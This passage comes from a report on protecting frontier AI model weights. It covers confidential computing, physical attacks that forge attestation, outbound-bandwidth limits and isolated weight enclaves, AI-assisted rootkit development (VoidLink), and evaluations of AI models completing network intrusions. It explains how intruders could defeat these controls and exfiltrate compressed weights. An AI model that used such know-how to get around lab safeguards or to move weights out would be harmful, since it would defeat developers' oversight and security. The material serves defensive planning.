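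The accelerator can't read that memory directly, so the driver inside the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the accelerator. The driver puts the encrypted weights in a staging area in ordinary memory, where the host could copy them but not decrypt them. The accelerator then fetches and decrypts them.

Accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they do. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, cite an earlier analysis of Nvidia's design which found that the accelerator blocks outside access to this memory but doesn't encrypt it. Their own tests fit that finding, since calculations inside the accelerator ran at almost exactly the same speed with confidential mode as without it. The accelerator's memory is therefore probably the second place where the weights are unencrypted. Nvidia's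 newer Blackwell accelerators encrypt the traffic on the direct links between them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two other arrangements. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the main processor handles the weights only in encrypted form. In the other, the operator attaches an accelerator with no confidential mode to a protected virtual machine. They warn that the second isn't fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

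### One compromised kernel or the other

On a host with a protected virtual machine, an intruder might take over the host's kernel or the one inside the virtual machine. The table applies to the Nvidia arrangement described above, provided the hardware works as designed.

| | Intruder controls the host's kernel | Intruder controls the kernel inside the protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in main memory | Encrypted | Readable |
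| Key to the stored weights | Out of reach | Readable while it is in memory |
| Data on its way to the accelerator | Encrypted | Readable before the driver encrypts it |
| Weights in accelerator memory | Blocked by the accelerator | Reachable through the driver |
| What the intruder can still do | Stop or slow the work, copy encrypted files, watch the timing and volume of traffic | Almost anything the training or serving job can do |

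In the first case, the intruder might be a cloud company's administrator, or a customer who has escaped from another virtual machine through a flaw like Januscape. On an ordinary host, either could read the weights. With confidential computing, they get only encrypted data, and even a well-hidden rootkit in the host's kernel gets them nothing more. They could still keep a copy of the encrypted files and hope to find the key later, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a separate risk.

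In the second case, the intruder might start in a container that a researcher built with a tampered software library. If that container runs inside the protected virtual machine, it shares a kernel with the training job. A flaw like Copy Fail would let the intruder take over that kernel, and the processor would then decrypt memory for the intruder as it does for the job. The boot measurements would still match, and the hypervisor couldn't search the memory for a rootkit.

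Container escapes, patching and rootkit detection therefore matter as much inside a protected virtual machine as on an unprotected host. The most useful precaution is to give each sensitive job its own protected virtual machine, with no other containers in it. Newer hardware makes this easier. Yin and Wang ran two protected virtual machines at once on a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators. Each virtual machine had two accelerators and could see only those two.

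The first case also depends on sound hardware, which operators sometimes don't have. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Operators should treat a processor model with a known flaw of this kind as unprotected until they confirm that a fix covers it.

### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

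In a 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could serve a model on hosts it doesn't trust. They assume the attacker already controls everything outside the protected environment, including the host, the network and the storage. This demanding assumption is the right one for a developer worried about hidden intruders.

The protected program in this design only receives encrypted weights and users' requests, runs the model and returns the answers. It can communicate with the host only through one predefined channel. Its code contains no secrets, so the developer can let others inspect it, and the same program can load many different models. Keeping the program small matters because protecting an entire virtual machine, the easiest option, brings a full operating system and its services inside the boundary. The table's second case concerns this extra software.

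Much of the paper is about who controls the key that decrypts the weights. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the protected program. A key service on the developer's own machines avoids this, but it must be reachable over an outside network and is hard to build well. The third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment. Under the paper's interpretation of RAND's requirements, this option is effectively mandatory for SL4 and SL5. For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a host needs to decrypt the weights.

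The system that builds the protected program needs guarding too. One defence is a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into two kinds. Systemic risks come from the technology the developer buys. Examples are a flaw in the processor's isolation or the accelerator's firmware, an infiltrated supplier, and a stolen signing key. The developer can do little about these except install fixes quickly and, at SL5, employ experts to look for unknown flaws.

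Introduced risks come from how the developer builds and runs the system. For instance, a protected program left in debug mode may let the host inspect it. If the key service still accepts a retired version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version and break into it. The paper also counts flaws in the Linux kernel and in AI libraries such as PyTorch as introduced risks when that software runs inside the boundary. This is sensible, because a laboratory can't redesign Intel's processors but can decide how much software it puts next to the weights.

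The paper covers only running a finished model, not training one. It also treats a group of linked accelerators as a single device, so it doesn't examine the security of the links between them. These are large omissions for a laboratory whose most valuable weights spend months on a training cluster.

### RAND's requirement and what is on sale

RAND made confidential computing part of its SL4 benchmark in 2024, with the qualification "when available". It set three conditions:

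- The protected environment must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside that environment and stored nowhere else.
- The environment must run only signed code that auditors have checked, and this code may output nothing except the model's responses.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was important, even though they disagreed a lot about the rest of SL4. But in mid-2024 RAND judged it "still nascent and not production-ready" and noted that the versions available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks.

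Developers can now rent confidential computing services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google's service includes protected virtual machines with H100 accelerators. The blog Unmitigated Risk dates Google's version for Kubernetes clusters to May 2025. Yin and Wang's 2026 tests show that a protected virtual machine can also use several Blackwell accelerators at once.

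RAND's judgement is therefore out of date for running models on a single server. It is less clearly out of date for training them on large clusters, and buying the technology doesn't by itself meet the three conditions. Commercial products still exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. The third condition is also hard to meet in practice. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms, with their many dependencies, would pass a strict security review. Taken literally, the condition also rules out training, since a training job has to output checkpoints. A reasonable adaptation would be to let the job export checkpoints only in encrypted form.

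*AI Security Priorities* suggests that much of this work remains to be done. Its experts ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

### What current accelerators lack

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or physically tampers with the chip. They find that current products fall short of this in three ways.

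The first concerns Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which rely on the main processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify their code. If that environment fails, so does the accelerator's protection, which explains the poor results in the second column of the table. The accelerator accepts instructions from the driver in the protected virtual machine and cannot detect when an intruder controls that driver.

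The second gap is that commercial products exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The third is that signature checks would not stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data.

Yin and Wang identify a further gap in servers that link several B300 accelerators. Software on the host sets up the switches that carry traffic between the accelerators, and attestation doesn't cover this software or the routes it chooses. The user of a protected virtual machine can confirm that the links are working and that each accelerator is in confidential mode, but has to trust the host for the rest. Encryption on the links limits what a malicious host could learn from misdirected traffic, but the host still partly remains in the laboratory's trusted computing base.

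Thiergart and colleagues consider two approaches promising. One is Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024 that removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, regardless of what the host's software does. Its firmware also attests to the sequence of tasks it runs, which addresses approved operations being run in an unapproved order.

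Such a design could keep the weights safe even when an intruder controls the kernel inside a protected virtual machine. If the weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the accelerator encrypts them again before it exports anything, neither kernel on the host holds usable weights. A container escape would give the intruder encrypted files and perhaps the ability to interrupt the job. Protection would then depend mostly on the accelerator's firmware, so a flaw there would be more serious than it is now. Ascend-CC is also a research design, and a laboratory can't get the same protection by changing a setting on the accelerators it already owns.

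The second approach doesn't need the manufacturer's help. The laboratory merges the small programs that run on the accelerator into larger ones, and permits only those it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may complicate building the software. The approach would probably suit a stable service for running a finished model better than research, where engineers constantly change the calculations.

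### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers published three physical attacks on protected memory in the autumn of 2025. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, captured data from that memory, but according to SecurityWeek they worked only on systems with older DDR4 memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites the Battering RAM paper, whose title describes the attack as "low-cost".

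The TEE.fail attack, which followed in October, works on the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. With such a key, they could pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000. An attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, control of its kernel.

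Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Both published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations.

A thousand dollars is also RAND's rough ceiling for an amateur operation, so the obstacle is physical access to the server rather than money. The manufacturers' position is defensible for a laboratory with its own guarded building, because someone who breaks in over the network can't carry out these attacks. It is much harder to defend for a laboratory that rents servers. Cloud companies often offer confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting the company that runs the machines, but that company's technicians have the physical access the attacks require.

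Forged attestation is worse than a leak from one server, because it could trick a key service into sending the weights' decryption key to a machine that doesn't protect it. The service can reduce this risk by accepting only listed processors that the laboratory has installed and keeps under guard. A thief would then have to reach one of those processors, since an attestation key taken from any other would be rejected.

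### The cost of running a model

Confidential mode slows communication between the CPU and the accelerators, and among the accelerators themselves, but it hardly slows the accelerators' arithmetic. How much performance a laboratory loses depends on how often its software transfers data between these processors.

Asad and Grunseid measured this on one server with eight B200 accelerators, running the same work with confidential mode on and off. With well-tuned software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its output on four accelerators and about 3% on eight. The loss was greater for short answers. In one series of tests, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for those of 2,048.

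Untuned software did far worse, with losses of 30% to 40%. A smaller model on one accelerator shows why. The software sent the accelerator about 185 separate commands for each step of generating text, and confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each:

185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the extra 2.2 milliseconds reduced the output by about a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay, and so does letting the processor prepare the next step while it waits for data. Neither change weakens the protection.

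If a service needs 1,000 accelerators without confidential mode, a 3% loss of throughput from enabling it means buying about 31 more, while a 35% loss means buying about 540 more. The engineering work to reduce that loss is worth doing before concluding that confidential computing is too expensive.

Yin and Wang found a similar spread on the B300. The loss was about 1% for a steady flow of requests below the server's capacity, and almost 28% for one heavily loaded model. In one test, changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss. The loss was larger on faster accelerators, because they finish the arithmetic sooner but communication takes just as long. For the older H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise reports high overhead for small requests and lower overhead for large ones.

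Both sets of Blackwell results come from people at companies that work in confidential computing, which gives them a reason to favour low figures. But both groups published bad results as well as good ones, and they agree on the cause. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of differences of a few per cent.

Models can also take longer to start in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model in this mode with standard software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for it. The difference would be noticeable at a laboratory that often restarts its hosts to clear out intruders.

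### The cost of training across many accelerators

Training requires much more communication than running a model, because the accelerators must combine their results at every step. An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found that each training step on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as on unprotected ones. For GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending the data in larger batches reduced that to about three times.

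Asad and Grunseid's 2026 results show a much smaller slowdown. On eight B200 accelerators, training took 11% to 13% longer in two of the three set-ups and 24% longer in the third, which used lower-precision numbers. The models and software differed from those in the earlier study, but Blackwell's encrypted links between accelerators probably explain much of the improvement.

If the cost of a training run rose in proportion to its length, a 13% longer run would have added about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4. That is a hundred times the illustrative cost of restarting a large cluster once. A laboratory might still accept the added cost to protect a model that a hostile state would spend more than $10 million to steal.

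These figures all come from accelerators in one server, but a large training run uses thousands of servers. In ordinary clusters, a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly. Nvidia's confidential mode blocked this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data bound for another server has to pass through the main processor and its encrypted staging area. They measured that path at about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. A 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so an exchange that would otherwise fill the link could take five times as long.

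They didn't measure how much this would slow a real training run, which depends on how much of the communication the software can do while the accelerators are calculating. A new hardware standard called TDISP should eventually let network cards and accelerators exchange data directly within the protected boundary, but it wasn't yet available on their system. Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the accelerator to prevent leaks, so engineers would lose some of their usual tools for finding out why a run is slow.

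For now, a laboratory has good reason to use confidential mode wherever it runs finished models, especially on rented servers. Before using confidential mode for a large training run, the laboratory should test its own training software on enough servers to measure the delay between them.

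## If an intruder stays hidden, can the weights still be kept from leaving?

A laboratory can't guarantee that its weights won't leave, but it can make exfiltration (moving stolen data out of a network) so slow that it is hardly worth attempting. Weights are very large, while most of what a training cluster legitimately sends out is small. A hard limit on outgoing data therefore lets the laboratory's work continue but forces even an undetected intruder to move terabytes through a slow connection. Greenblatt (2024) made an early, detailed case for this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The limit is much less useful on systems that serve the public, and it does not protect small secrets.

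### Size divided by rate

The shortest time in which a thief can send out a model is:

time = size ÷ rate

For 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, over a connection of 1 gigabit per second:

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes (a quarter of the precision) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
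| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 months |

It is safer to plan with the last column, because a thief can round the weights before sending them, as developers do before deploying a model. RAND advises laboratories to assume four bits per weight even if they store sixteen. The thief may not need every weight either. Many large models are built from parts called experts, only some of which are active at a time, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that stronger compression could cut the time a theft takes from months to days, although its main tests used small models.

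RAND therefore recommends assuming the weights are only a tenth of their stored size, or preferably less. The 2-terabyte model would then take about six months to exfiltrate at 100 kilobits per second.

A slow theft gives the thief an older model, and it gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the second effect:

chance of escaping detection = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

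If the daily chance of detection is 1%, a thief who needs 4.6 days goes undetected about 95% of the time, and one who needs 15 months about 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent, and a monitor that misses a rootkit today will probably miss it tomorrow. The extra months help most if the laboratory uses them to do something different, such as rebuilding hosts or examining memory from outside.

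### Where to put the limit

Linux can limit its own outgoing traffic, but an intruder who controls the kernel can remove that limit. The same may be true of a limit on the host's network card if the host can change the card's settings. A switch is outside the host's control, but it also runs software, and an intruder with a network administrator's password could reconfigure it.

For SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables that can carry only so much data. Nobody can speed up such a cable from a keyboard. The limit has to cover all outgoing connections added together, because a forgotten backup line or management network would let the thief avoid it. RAND suggests a total of 5% of the weights' size per year, while noting that the right figure needs more research. For a 2-terabyte model:

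5% × 2 terabytes = 100 gigabytes per year ≈ 25 kilobits per second

This is slower than a late-1990s telephone modem. Even the 500-gigabyte version would take five years.

Incoming data can still move quickly. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers upload code and data to a server that holds the weights, and a separate connection returns at most 400 kilobytes of results an hour. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. If all 50 accounts used their full allowances, 600 gigabytes would leave each year. That is 30% of a 2-terabyte model, whereas RAND's suggested total for this arrangement is 1%. An intruder who controlled all the accounts could take the 500-gigabyte version in ten months, so the laboratory should enforce the total as well as the individual allowances.

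The limit also has to apply to the outside connections of every machine that can hold the weights. An intruder can copy 2 terabytes to another host in 40 seconds over a fast link inside a cluster, and if that host has an unrestricted connection to the outside, the slow cable doesn't keep the weights from leaving.

### Weight enclaves

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the design of a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks for systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models. Staff train, fine-tune and run these models in the enclaves, and study their internal workings there. They do other research in the wider network, where they can use less capable models.

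Only code that the laboratory has tested, approved and signed can run in an enclave. Hardware limits the data going out, which is supposed to prevent the theft of a model even if all detection fails. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, so any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives, protected by guards or similar measures.

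The draft includes several ways to work over a slow connection. A model that reasons at length before answering can send out only the answer. Software inside the enclave can combine the results of an experiment and export only the summary. A powerful model could also write a short plan for an experiment that less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

All this depends on the models being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a laboratory needs other controls where they aren't. They also don't give a figure for the limit, which is to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker, so it is hard to judge how much ordinary work an enclave would disrupt.

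### A service with many users

The assumption fails most clearly for a popular chatbot. The blog post *Text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit high enough to serve customers would therefore let the weights out in about a day. According to a reply defending Greenblatt's post, it is also reasonably likely that a laboratory's normal outflow is similar in scale to its best model.

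A thief who used the whole connection for a day would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. Using only the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods would attract less attention. If a service may send 1 terabyte a day and its customers use 800 gigabytes, the thief could use the remaining 200 gigabytes to send out the 500-gigabyte version of the larger model in two and a half days. The operator can slow this by keeping less spare capacity. Dividing the service among several data centres, each with a lower limit, also helps if the intruder is in only one of them.

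Another option is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* by placing a copy of the same small language model on each side of the boundary. The small model predicts the next piece of text, and the better its predictions, the less data the sender needs to transmit. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about 18% of its original size, or 9% when they adapted the small model to the topic. With the blog post's round numbers, a reduction to 9% would lengthen the time needed to copy the weights out from one day to about 11. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the large model to restate its answer briefly before compression reduced the size to about 3%, which would lengthen that time to about a month. The customer then receives the shorter answer, however.

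Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about what might be wrong with it, which the large model answers. On easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve. But much of the improvement came from giving the small model a second try. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% with the large model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions. One of the paper's co-authors acknowledges in the blog post that the method isn't ready for real use. For now, ordinary compression is more practical, though it takes some extra computing.

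An operator can also make the permitted traffic harder to misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for hidden data and recommends that no message leave the server unless it answers an incoming request. Under that rule, an intruder on the server can't just start sending files to an outside address. The thief would need customer accounts to receive the data, so the paper combines the rule with identity checks on users.

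A laboratory at SL5 would avoid most of these problems by not offering the model to the public from this network. The draft is mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect a model's value to come increasingly from internal use. They may be right about a few models, but a company that earns its income from customers will not want to restrict its main product this way.

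### Training in more than one place

Accelerators that train one model in two data centres have to exchange gradients, and a full set for a model of one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Even one exchange a day would need a fast link:

16 trillion bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 185 megabits per second

A thief could also send the full weights over that link in a day. Encrypting the link protects against someone who taps the cable, but not against an intruder with access at both ends.

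Under the SL5 draft, the exchange between sites would have to happen on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day on drives, and they invite evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough against a hostile state. The rule is a minor constraint for a laboratory that can fit its training run into one facility, but it could limit which models a laboratory can train if its accelerators are already spread over several regions.

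RAND's SL5 benchmark has stricter rules for drives than the draft does. Several people must approve anything that leaves an isolated network, each storage device must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, and the total leaving by all routes may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. RAND makes an exception for moving the weights in specialised tamper-proof hardware, which did not exist when RAND wrote the report. A daily exchange of gradients on drives would exceed the monthly limit on the first day.

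### What still gets out

The most valuable information in the cluster may be small. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 task force, points out that an algorithmic secret, such as a better way to train a model, can be a few lines of code. At 100 kilobits per second, an intruder could send out a megabyte of source code in 80 seconds.

If a thief has already copied the encrypted weights from a backup outside the boundary, only the decryption key still has to leave, and a 256-bit key takes about three thousandths of a second to send. Encrypted copies therefore belong inside the boundary too.

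Limits on outgoing data also protect smaller models less. A model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each is 4 gigabytes and would take under four days to copy out at the same rate. RAND warns that these limits may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous. Companies that customise a public model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, already have this problem. According to the blog post, a typical adapter is 10 to 200 megabytes, which even a very slow connection can carry in less than five hours.

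The limit also offers no protection against sabotage, because an intruder who never sends anything out can still damage a training run or alter the finished weights. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow as AI speeds up AI research, because a laboratory that loses a few weeks might never catch up. The enclave's approved-code rule does offer some protection.

### The dispute among RAND's experts

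RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Much of this disagreement may arise because the experts had different systems in mind. The optimists have the better case for a research server that returns test scores, since it can work over a very slow connection. A chatbot that sends out as much data in text each day as its weights contain can't, and a limit loose enough for its customers gives an intruder most of the capacity they need. RAND didn't settle the disagreement, but it made the output limit one of three options for researchers' access at SL3 and a requirement for all connections at SL4. That was reasonable because the limit is one of the few defences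 that still work after an intruder has taken over the kernel. A laboratory aiming for SL4 therefore has to avoid giving every system the loose limit that its busiest public services need.

### What Anthropic has deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing traffic) among more than 100 security measures introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing the weights, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic. Because this blocking depends on detection, it is a weaker guarantee than the hard cap in the SL5 draft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove a model before being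 detected.

To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other laboratories could expect the same benefit before they choose a final limit.

Later statements reveal little about how far the limits have tightened. A comment under the blog post on text compression quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as referring to "multi-terabyte model weights", so the models were still large enough for the approach to make sense. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in April 2026, leaves out some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, though all full-time employees and the board can read the full version. This secrecy is sensible because knowing the limit would help a thief plan, but an outside auditor could still divide the size of the smallest useful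 copy by the limit and publish only whether sending it out would take longer than, say, a year.

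## Has AI made stealthy server malware quicker to build?

AI has made this malware quicker to write. The clearest evidence is VoidLink, the Linux framework with three kinds of rootkit. Its developer seems to have produced a working version in about a week with an AI coding assistant, but this is a single case, and the developer was skilled and didn't start from scratch. To steal model weights, an attacker also has to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to gain access) and run the intrusion. During 2026, researchers measured AI's progress on these tasks much more thoroughly.

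### From plan to working malware

Check Point Research at first thought VoidLink came from a well-funded team. It changed its mind because of the source code, test reports and planning documents exposed in a server directory that the developer had left open. The plans divided the work among three teams, each with its own programming language. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025 and covers 20 weeks. Other files extend the schedule to 30 weeks or more.

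A test report dated 4 December, one week after the first plan, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. By then someone had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, where Check Point found it. The company concluded that the three teams were not real. It thinks one person had an AI assistant write the plans and then carry them out. The assistant was TRAE SOLO, the paid version of ByteDance's programming tool.

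Many legitimate programmers work the same way. They have the AI write a detailed specification first, with coding rules and tests, and then build the program in short stages. Each stage ends with working code they can return to if the AI breaks something later. The programmer mostly reviews and tests the code and revises the plan. VoidLink's code followed its written rules so closely that Check Point saw little room for doubt about where it came from.

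Check Point's researchers also gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same programming tool, and the model wrote code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This makes it credible that AI wrote the original. But the researchers started with a finished design, so they didn't test how much the developer's own knowledge had contributed. They also gave no measure of how similar the two programs were.

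### How much of the speed came from AI

The 30-week estimate for building VoidLink comes from the AI's own plan, and nobody has checked it against a human team. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink as normally a 30-week effort for three teams, which comes close to saying that AI did 30 weeks of work in one. The one-week figure is better supported, but only its end date has outside evidence, from the copy on VirusTotal. The start date depends on timestamps in the developer's files.

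The developer also had a head start. Check Point found signs that the project began with a small existing codebase, which the AI then completely rewrote. If Talos is right that the earliest victims had version 1.0, the week in November produced a new version of something the developer had already built and used, which is still fast but much easier than creating the framework from scratch in a week.

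The number of lines is also a poor measure. It averages about 12,600 lines a day, more than anyone could write or carefully review, but AI models tend to write long code, and some of VoidLink's plugins were near-duplicates or didn't work. The kernel code, which does most of the hiding and is the hardest part to get right, is short. The longest kernel module Elastic Security Labs found has 1,148 lines.

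Elastic studied a separate collection of files, which it attributes to the same developer. The files point to a slower process than the one-week figure suggests. They include ten successive versions of one program for hiding network connections and six of another for hiding running programs. Elastic thinks it most likely that a person set the requirements and tested the code, while an AI model wrote it and revised it when something failed. Elastic doesn't say how long the revisions took, so the one-week figure may not apply to these rootkits.

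Elastic's evidence for AI involvement is mostly stylistic. The comments in the code explain things any kernel programmer would know, and some discuss several approaches before settling on one. Style alone would be weak evidence, since people copy each other's code, but it is consistent with the dated plans that Check Point found.

Elastic and Check Point differ on how much skill is needed. Elastic thinks that an operator with moderate knowledge of Linux can now produce a kernel rootkit with an AI assistant. Check Point attributes VoidLink to someone with deep security knowledge who worked in a disciplined way. Check Point's view fits VoidLink better, because somebody had to choose a sensible design and recognise when the code wasn't working correctly. Elastic may still be right about simpler rootkits. Both companies sell security products and so have a commercial reason to stress the danger,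 but the documents and code they describe are specific enough to take seriously.

VoidLink is also a rare case in which outsiders could see how the malware was made. Check Point couldn't tell from the finished program that AI had written it, and found out only because the developer was careless. There may therefore be many similar projects or hardly any. The AI use Check Point saw on criminal forums in January and February 2026 was much less impressive. Most users asked AI models for malware as if they were typing into a search engine, and their results remained fairly unsophisticated. More capable developers leave fewer traces on forums, so this evidence probably understates what they were doing.

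### Finding flaws and writing exploits

AI is already good at finding the flaws that give an attacker a way in and then root access. For example, an AI search that followed a researcher's hunch found Copy Fail in about an hour. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

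The most useful test results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) compared two OpenAI models. In its FrontierCyber test, a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a set goal. CyScenarioBench covers a whole attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes. A third test consists of short tasks, some of them about evading detection.

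| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks on evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least twice as well as the older model on most of these. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or the samples are small. The zeros in the elite row matter to a laboratory because its own systems ought to be among the hardest targets. But GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on hard challenges, so nobody should assume that the next model will also score zero on elite ones.

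FrontierCyber combines finding a flaw with exploiting it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that covers only writing exploits. A perfect score means the test is now too easy to show further progress. Gooding also reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own, which is stronger evidence because nobody had prepared those problems for it.

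OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular's elite results are a little hard to reconcile with the first criterion, but OpenAI and Irregular may define a hardened target differently.

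### Building malware that lasts

Of the four tasks, the evidence is thinnest for building durable malware. In Irregular's results, evasion is the only skill that hardly improved, while scores for finding flaws and running whole attacks rose sharply. Irregular's tests are short tasks, so they can't show whether a model could write a rootkit that stays hidden on a busy server for months. The best public evidence on that is still VoidLink, which a person and an AI model made together.

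AI will probably improve more slowly at hiding malware than at finding software flaws, because stealth is harder to test. A model looking for a flaw can try an exploit and see at once whether it works. Whether a rootkit escapes notice depends on what the defender is watching, and the attacker may get no feedback until the defender finds it. An attacker can test against copies of common security products, but testing against a laboratory's private monitoring is harder.

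VoidLink mostly used familiar hiding methods, although Elastic had rarely seen a kernel module and an eBPF program combined in this way. Defences against these methods, such as module signing, therefore work just as well when AI has written the code. AI is a bigger problem for antivirus engines that recognise known files. If a developer can rebuild a framework in a week, each victim could get a different version, and a sample from one victim would do much less to help protect the others.

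### Running an intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether AI models can attack a simulated company network from start to finish. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

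AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the standard recommendations for defending a company. AISI published the results on 1 December.

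| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

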